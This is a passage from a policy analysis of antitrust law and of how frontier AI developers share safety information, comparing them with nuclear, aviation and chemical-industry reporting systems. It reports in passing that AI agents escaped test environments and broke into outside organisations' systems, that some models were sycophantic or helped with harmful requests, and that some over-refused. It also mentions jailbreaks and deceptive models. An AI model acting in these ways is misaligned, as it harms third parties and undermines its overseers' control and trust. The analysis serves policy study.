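In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a statement saying that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details, such as traces that help defenders recognise an attack, not prices, output or strategic plans.

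The statement drew on a letter that the Justice Department had sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, which also does research for nuclear utilities. The institute had proposed an exchange of cybersecurity information, and the department did not object, partly because members would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI developers could easily avoid discussing prices and purchasing, but avoiding future products would be harder because describing a fault in an unreleased model reveals something about a future product.

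In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The 2014 statement had only described how two agencies would use their discretion. The Act has an expiry date, and it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress extended it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some sharing of research between AI developers. He would still prefer Congress to say so expressly.

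In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. According to Felstead, they did so because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how antitrust law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

The guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and another covered joint research when at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. An exchange among all the leading AI developers would probably have qualified for neither, so AI companies mainly lost an official explanation of how the agencies would assess a collaboration outside the zones.

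### Amodei's request

The subject became urgent in September 2026. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers. He proposed three steps:

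1. Each company gives independent evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step needs no agreement between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

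An antitrust waiver that lets companies talk to each other is much narrower than one that lets them agree to limit progress, and some companies apparently wanted the broader one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

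Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing but said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The following day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### What the officials said

Current and former antitrust officials mostly rejected the idea of an exemption, according to replies collected in a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, said that existing laws already covered dangerous products.

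Others were more encouraging about safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until the end of the Biden administration, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who led the division in September, cited the 2014 cyber statement as a model and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

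Ferguson's 2024 vote is compatible with his opposition to a waiver, because guidelines explain how the agencies read the law, while an exemption suspends it. But his remark does not address the narrower request for permission to hold certain safety conversations, which could also help a new competitor if it could join them.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and they seek an injunction and damages of three times the loss.

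The damages could be large. If, for illustration, 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a jury found that a slowdown had cut the value of the service by 5% for a year, the loss would be $120m and the damages three times that, $360m. Under antitrust law, any one of the defendants could have to pay the whole amount.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

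Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow, but call the companies' plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough, and a chief executive's praise for a competitor's essay is not necessarily a promise. Lehane's statement may help them more, but that depends on what the companies were working on. Several weeks of joint work on safety tests would be very different from several weeks on release dates.

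Even a weak case can discourage sharing. The plaintiffs are using a public request for legal permission as evidence against the company that made it, so other companies have a reason to ask in private or not at all. A cautious lawyer might also advise against exchanges that the law probably allows, because notes from a meeting about incidents could show that the companies also discussed pace. This raises *c*, the cost of exposure in the earlier formula.

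### Incidents and pace

Officials and lawyers disagree less about sharing incidents than about agreeing on pace. The table sets out how an antitrust lawyer might sort the main proposals:

| What the developers do | Closest precedent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a past incident and its repair | 2014 cyber statement | Probably lawful |
| Test one another's released models | Joint research | Probably lawful |
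| Reveal when unreleased models will be ready | Cases on exchanging private business data | Risky |
| Require models to pass the same safety tests before release | Industry standards | Depends on the details |
| Agree to pause or slow development | Limits on output | Possibly illegal per se |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires judges to assess qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow such agreements for specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

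A plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, described in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), combines both kinds of cooperation. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. The notice resembles an INPO alert, but the other developers' promise to stop work creates the legal risk.

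If each developer decides for itself how to respond to the notice, there is no agreement to limit output, but a rival may not pause. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Hiring a common auditor to run the tests and order the pauses would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's product.

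Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly argues that companies that agree to slow down together are in a much worse legal position than companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timetables. The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a judge classifies as a naked restriction on output.

Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat AI more leniently, because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But they would have to distinguish or narrow *Professional Engineers* to do so, and a company that relied on such leniency could spend years in court. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain level of capability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

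### New guidance

The two agencies have been working to replace the withdrawn guidelines. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specifically on AI safety.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts without attributing their answers by name. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One criticised the Chamber's wording of the case for relying on existing law alone, because it seemed to invite officials, and perhaps judges, to weigh safety against lost competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such weighing. This objection applies to limits on the pace of AI development, but officials who approved an exchange of incident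 reports would have little lost competition to weigh.

Without waiting for general guidelines, developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, as the Electric Power Research Institute did. In the letter, the department explains how it would view the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, and one wanted prompt replies. Such a letter would not prevent a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general, although a judge might find it persuasive. It would also require the companies to write down in advance which subjects they would not discuss.

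## Testing what makes sharing last

Five conditions might explain why rival firms keep sharing safety information after the alarm that brought them together has faded: the firms have been through a crisis, a regulator could impose something worse if they stopped, they lose something by staying silent, a trusted intermediary holds the reports, or the data is worth little to competitors. The table compares six systems on all five.

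| System | Crisis | Regulator that could impose worse | Cost of silence | Trusted intermediary | Data of little value to rivals | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO event reports | Three Mile Island | NRC | Low ratings, dearer insurance, suspension | INPO, owned by the utilities | Mostly | Running since 1980 |
| Pilots' reports to NASA (ASRS) | TWA Flight 514 | FAA | Loss of immunity | NASA | Yes | Running since 1976 |
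| Airlines' data pool (ASIAS) | None of its own | FAA | Loss of benchmarks | MITRE | Yes, without names | Running since 2007 |
| Trial registration | Paroxetine | FDA, under a weak law | No publication in leading journals | None | No | Running since 2005 |
| Trial results reporting | Paroxetine and Vioxx | FDA | Fines, never imposed | None | Partly | Running, with almost 30% of results missing |
| Animal studies (eTOX) | None | None | None | Lhasa | Mostly, because the studies are old | Grant over; unclear whether firms still contribute |

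Most of the systems still running had a crisis and a regulator behind them, but this doesn't prove that they needed either. eTOX had neither, and its members lost nothing by staying silent, so any of these three conditions could explain why it may have stopped growing. Its fixed-term grant may also be enough to explain it.

An intermediary seems to matter less. Trial registration has lasted two decades without one, and eTOX received late and uneven contributions despite having one. An intermediary is probably useful only where reports have to stay confidential. Trial registration also shows that firms will share data their rivals can use.

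There is better evidence that the consequences of silence matter, because in the drug industry they changed while most other conditions stayed the same. Companies had the same rivals and secrets in 2005 as in 2004, but trial registrations jumped as the journal editors' deadline passed. The paroxetine scandal was still recent, though, and may also have contributed.

The condition that companies must lose something by staying silent doesn't require punishment, but if it covers fines, insurance and missing benchmarks, it will fit almost any sharing system that survives. It needs testing against an industry that organised a response to a crisis without making companies lose anything by staying silent.

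### Responsible Care

The chemical industry did this after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the members of its main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

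Responsible Care was broader than a reporting system. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, waste and customer safety. One principle committed members to "sharing experiences" with other companies that handle chemicals, and the association ran workshops where firms compared methods.

The codes specified what firms should set up, but not what results they had to achieve. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target, and even a plan to use less office paper could have qualified. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never expelled a firm for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly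 because antitrust law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic emissions that US plants must report, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the typical emissions of similar-sized plants making the same kind of product.

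The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business. They also improved more slowly after the programme started. Nonmembers' yearly rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' rate by less than 2. On the measure that adjusts for size and product, members fell behind each year by about a ninth of a standard deviation (the typical spread in firms' yearly changes).

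The evidence that members did worse is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

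King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Outsiders could not tell a diligent member from an idle one, so a poor performer could gain respectability by joining and then do little. The trade association defended itself in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying it had since replaced the codes with a modernized management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

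### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found an even larger gap in pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by nonmembers. Over the same years, plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average.

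The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they examined 2,963 plants over the same period. Membership lowered the number of accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe reportable accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

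That estimate depends on how they dealt with firms' choice to join. Firms that already take safety seriously may be more likely to join, which would make the programme look better than it is. So they looked for something that pushed firms to join without affecting accidents directly, and chose regulators' pressure on firms over pollution. If that pressure also made managers more careful about explosions, the estimate is too high.

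Matching members' plants with similar-looking nonmembers' plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The 69.3% figure implies a starting rate of about 4.3, so the matched estimate would be a cut of roughly 15%. Matching cannot adjust for differences the data don't record, such as how cautious a chief executive is.

If both sets of findings are right, the most likely explanation is that a firm bears much of the harm from its own accidents. An explosion stops production, injures employees and makes the news, so a manager has reason to use a competitor's advice even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from steady emissions, by contrast, falls on people outside the plant. Reporting faults and near misses is more like preventing accidents than cutting emissions. This makes Responsible Care a less discouraging precedent for safety sharing than the pollution studies alone suggest,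 although it is easier to encourage firms to use advice than to give it.

### Outside checks

The trade association tightened its checks in stages. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how reviews by people from other companies replaced self-assessment in 1996. These reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations.

In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested members' openness by telephoning 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% were willing and able to share the required information.

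From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor and recertified every three years. Li and colleagues compared members with nonmembers before and after this change, using the difference-in-differences method that Hausman applied to reactors. They found no significant effect on accidents among 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. Their published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reached the same conclusion with a smaller sample of 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* also found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

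Certification may have come too late to prevent many accidents. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found one in an earlier period. Li and colleagues suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that nonmembers had caught up. They write that by 2002 the association itself recognized that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements.

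Still, the results suggest that an audit should not be treated as a penalty. An auditor can identify members who are falling short, but they will change only if the finding has consequences. Andrew King made a similar point in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, arguing that effective programmes use third parties to check compliance and rely on the threat of government regulation or the power of campaign groups to discipline members.

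### Why firms kept a programme with so little effect

Responsible Care has lasted anyway. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. Nearly 1,200 US facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

Barnett and King offer a reason. In their study, one firm's accident almost stopped lowering other firms' share prices once the programme began. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and measured how far the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations differed from their expected values over the following five days.

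Barnett and King then separated accidents at member firms from the rest. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association reduced other firms' share value by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. After it began, that difference disappeared. Once they had accounted for this, they found no significant evidence that the programme also helped the industry more generally. They also tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the leak did not explain the change.

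So a shared trade body can limit the damage that one firm's accident does to others. Barnett and King attribute this to information. Members opened their plants to thousands of tours, large firms helped small ones after accidents, and the association improved its emergency response centre. The association also spent millions on advertising, and we cannot tell from share prices how much of this effect came from better information and how much from better publicity.

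This matters for the crisis explanation because firms want to repair their reputation after a disaster, and sharing safety data is only one way to do it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem, whereas a fishermen's union can't protect its fish that way. The chemical association was badly placed to resist that temptation because manufacturers had founded it to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

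The offshore drilling industry faced the same question after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and did not want the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying body, to run it. The industry nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the petroleum institute, so the center has to criticize companies that its parent organisation defends. Nuclear utilities had used INPO to inspect plants and a separate organisation to lobby in Washington.

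### How much the cases can prove

Penalties are the most obvious difference between INPO and Responsible Care, but there are others. King and Lenox cite Rees, who had studied both and pointed out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation reduced the competition between them. The industry also had what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the NRC. Any of these differences could explain why nuclear utilities responded to their peers when chemical companies did not.

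These cases suggest that a regulator strengthens a sharing system when a firm's standing in that system affects what the regulator lets it do. A utility suspended from INPO might lose the insurance that the NRC requires. Nuclear power is the only one of these cases in which the connection is so direct. A powerful regulator alone is not enough. US chemical plants answered to both the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and the latter issued a new standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992, but neither agency enforced the trade association's codes.

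There is more evidence that crises explain why firms organise in the first place. Jennifer Nash compared US trade associations' environmental codes and found that they emerged only in industries that the public or the government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. But eTOX began without a disaster, and Responsible Care followed one of the worst disasters in history without making its members reduce pollution any faster. A crisis seems to get rivals to cooperate more reliably than it makes them candid.

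All of this evidence comes from systems that survived long enough for someone to study them. Suppose disasters strike 30 industries, six of them start sharing data, and three of those systems last. A researcher who looks only at those three will find a disaster behind every success, although 27 of the disasters led to nothing lasting. If all six systems had a trusted intermediary, the researcher will also credit the intermediary, although the three that failed had one too. People looking for a model to copy also choose survivors. For example, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) proposed the nuclear institute as a model for electric utilities.

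Failures are also harder to document. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law already required plants to publish their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A private exchange that dissolves may leave no public record of what its members shared or why they stopped.

The airline reporting programmes that lapsed between 2006 and 2008 are a rare exception. The industry had been through crises, the FAA could punish the pilots, and the reports had little commercial value. The programmes lapsed because of disputes over discipline, and protection for the person who reports is not one of the five conditions.

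## What frontier AI developers tell one another

The leading AI developers began sharing safety information without a disaster to prompt them. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, and in March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of their most advanced models. This appears to be the only standing arrangement through which rival developers give one another safety information. The other channels that existed or had been proposed by December 2026 either informed a government or the public, or had not yet started.

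### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).
- Threats from outsiders who try to steal or manipulate a model.
- "Capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

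By May 2026 six companies were taking part in the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was not. The Forum is the trusted intermediary and, like INPO, belongs to the industry. According to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum has built a legal and technical system that keeps the exchange confidential, protects members' intellectual property and keeps them within antitrust law.

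The agreement also limits how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company that hears about a new jailbreak may use it to test its own models or strengthen their defences.

This limit matters most for capabilities of concern, where safety data and progress data overlap. A developer that warns its rivals that a new model can find software flaws without help also tells them how good the model is. INPO has a similar rule, but AI developers, unlike most utilities, compete over the technology itself, and a rival that follows the rule still knows what is possible.

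The three categories have no clear place for failures in a developer's own operations. Most of INPO's and NASA's reports describe failures of this kind, such as a valve that stuck or a chart that a crew misread. The Forum's list mainly covers attacks on models and what models can do. If an agent escaped a developer's test environment, the developer could report the escape under autonomy, but that category concerns the model's abilities, and other developers would most need to know how the developer's precautions failed.

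The Forum says its members have shared jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has also used the material to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These claims are plausible, but its updates don't include the number of reports, the companies that sent them or any fixes that followed. NASA publishes a monthly count of reports and alerts without naming airlines, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain the lack of figures.

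The published terms also don't mention a penalty for members that contribute little. Outsiders don't have access, but a member that shares little can apparently read as much as one that shares a lot, a weakness eTOX also had.

### Sharing against copiers

The clearest example of the Forum at work concerns a commercial threat. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Developers often distill their own models, but the three companies objected to outsiders, especially in China, doing so without permission and in breach of their terms of service.

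OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials have estimated that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person who had seen the findings. The companies also have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone create a deadly pathogen.

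Under the earlier payoff model, this information is unusually easy to share. A cheap imitation of any member's model could take customers from all of them, so each gains when another catches a copier. A company also risks little blame by reporting an outsider's attack. Even so, people familiar with the effort told the newspaper that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies shared. Companies that hesitate to share information that protects all their profits will probably be more reluctant to disclose their own mistakes.

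### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, using the same interface that outside programmers use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the filters would not block the tests. The companies exchanged results to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

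Anthropic's researchers had one copy of Claude play users in thousands of simulated conversations and another score the replies. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

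OpenAI (2025) in turn tested Claude and found that it was good at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, but weaker than o3 at resisting some jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more false answers.

The two sets of tests complemented each other, and a company that relied only on its own would have a partial picture of its models' faults. In Anthropic's scenarios it was o3 that refused too often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, but some scenarios, such as those in which a model might report wrongdoing to outsiders, were useful because they were less conventional.

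This exercise was much more limited than an INPO evaluation. The researchers saw only a rival's product, largely as a customer would, and Anthropic's team could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results appeared. The exercise did transfer safety data between competitors. Covering only released models kept most progress data out of it, but also meant it would have missed a fault that appears only in an unreleased model.

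OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated the exercise. In September 2026 Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described ongoing talks on a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, under which neither company would keep the other's data. But the report it drew on, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, dated the idea to the "recent past", before that summer's security incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage, and concludes that voluntary safety agreements contain a trap they cannot escape. One failed contract is weak evidence for that, since the same two companies had completed a voluntary exercise the year before.

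### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

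OpenAI and independent investigators did not publish their full reports until 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Google also admitted incidents (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models against real people and organisations.

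The order of events resembles that of Three Mile Island and the Dulles crash, which both came after warnings. Anthropic's tests were already going wrong in April, and OpenAI's went wrong in July. If Anthropic had noticed the first case at the time and told the other members of the Forum, OpenAI could have checked its test environments before its agents reached Hugging Face. But Anthropic may not have noticed, and a warning would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it.

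Rivals could read about the incidents once they were public, like anyone else. Public disclosure spreads lessons fairly well, since it also reaches smaller developers and the organisations that agents might enter. But it reveals only what the company chooses to publish, and in these cases it came weeks or months after the event.

### Duties to tell a government

Three laws oblige developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents:

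| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
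| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incidents much like California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act, for models that pose a systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

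None of the three gives developers access to one another's reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish a yearly summary without names. Rivals might learn from the summary, for example, that two developers lost control of a model in the past year, but probably not how to prevent it.

The triggers also leave out most near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California would not have counted it as a loss of control, although another part of the state's definition might have covered it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said in October that serious failures and near misses "may not trigger existing reporting requirements" but could still offer lessons.

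The Forum thinks this is partly right. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. It also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to a legal duty to report.

The nuclear industry's history suggests the opposite. INPO coped with many reports, most of them minor, and the legal duty to file them made it less risky for utilities to share them. A narrow duty leaves an AI developer's near misses private, so sending one to the Forum means creating a sensitive document that nobody required. The Forum's worry would be fair if the law punished whoever reported an honest mistake, but that would be a reason to grant limited immunity, as the FAA does for pilots, more than to keep the duty narrow.

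### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which by then had more than 120 member organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel designed for near misses. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped to draft it, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. None of the five belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. They supply chips, software and security to people who use AI or, like Hugging Face, have been attacked.

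Under the draft, an organisation would report an AI security incident or near miss in confidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the exchange would notify anyone affected, analyse the causes with the organisation and publish guidance for others, such as tests or rules for detecting similar behaviour. The review would cover human operations and monitoring as well as the model, which fills the gap in the Forum's list. The draft principles call for "timely" notification of those affected and bar any single vendor from controlling the findings.

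The exchange's weakness is that it offers companies little legal protection. A company that reported an incident would keep all its existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. A private body can promise confidentiality, but it cannot waive a fine, as the FAA does for pilots, or stop a court from demanding documents. A company's lawyers would have to weigh the value of reporting an incident against the chance that the report would be used in a lawsuit.

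The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as the start of a public discussion. In September, the alliance moved to the foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, and NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer it, according to Techzine. The exchange had not yet begun, and it would depend on whether the leading developers, whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents, chose to report to a body that others had designed.

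### A standards body and embedded evaluators

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body, paid for mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

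Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It had not launched by late September, and OpenAI had said only that work was in progress. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House.

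The planned authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. If developers had to send it their incident reports and it passed on the lessons, it could become AI's closest equivalent to INPO. But nobody has yet defined its enforcement powers, and INPO drew much of its strength from the NRC. Comparing the authority to FINRA is misleading in the same way, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and brokers generally need to belong to FINRA to do business with the public.

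Smaller developers have another objection. Aiden Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for rules but disputed who writes them and who gets to take part. Nuclear utilities avoided this problem because they all joined INPO from the start.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also each promised to give independent evaluators access like that of an employee. These evaluators could see a failed test or a near miss that the company would never have reported, and might then make it public. The information could reach rivals more directly if one organisation placed staff in several companies, as INPO's borrowed specialists carry ideas from plant to plant.

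How much evaluators can pass on depends on their contracts. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The fear is reasonable, since someone with an employee's access will see a great deal of progress data. But a company that can remove trade secrets from a report may also be able to remove embarrassing findings. Letting a neutral third party decide what counts as a secret would protect trade secrets without letting companies hide those findings. MITRE already does something similar when it removes details that identify airlines.

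### What governments have arranged

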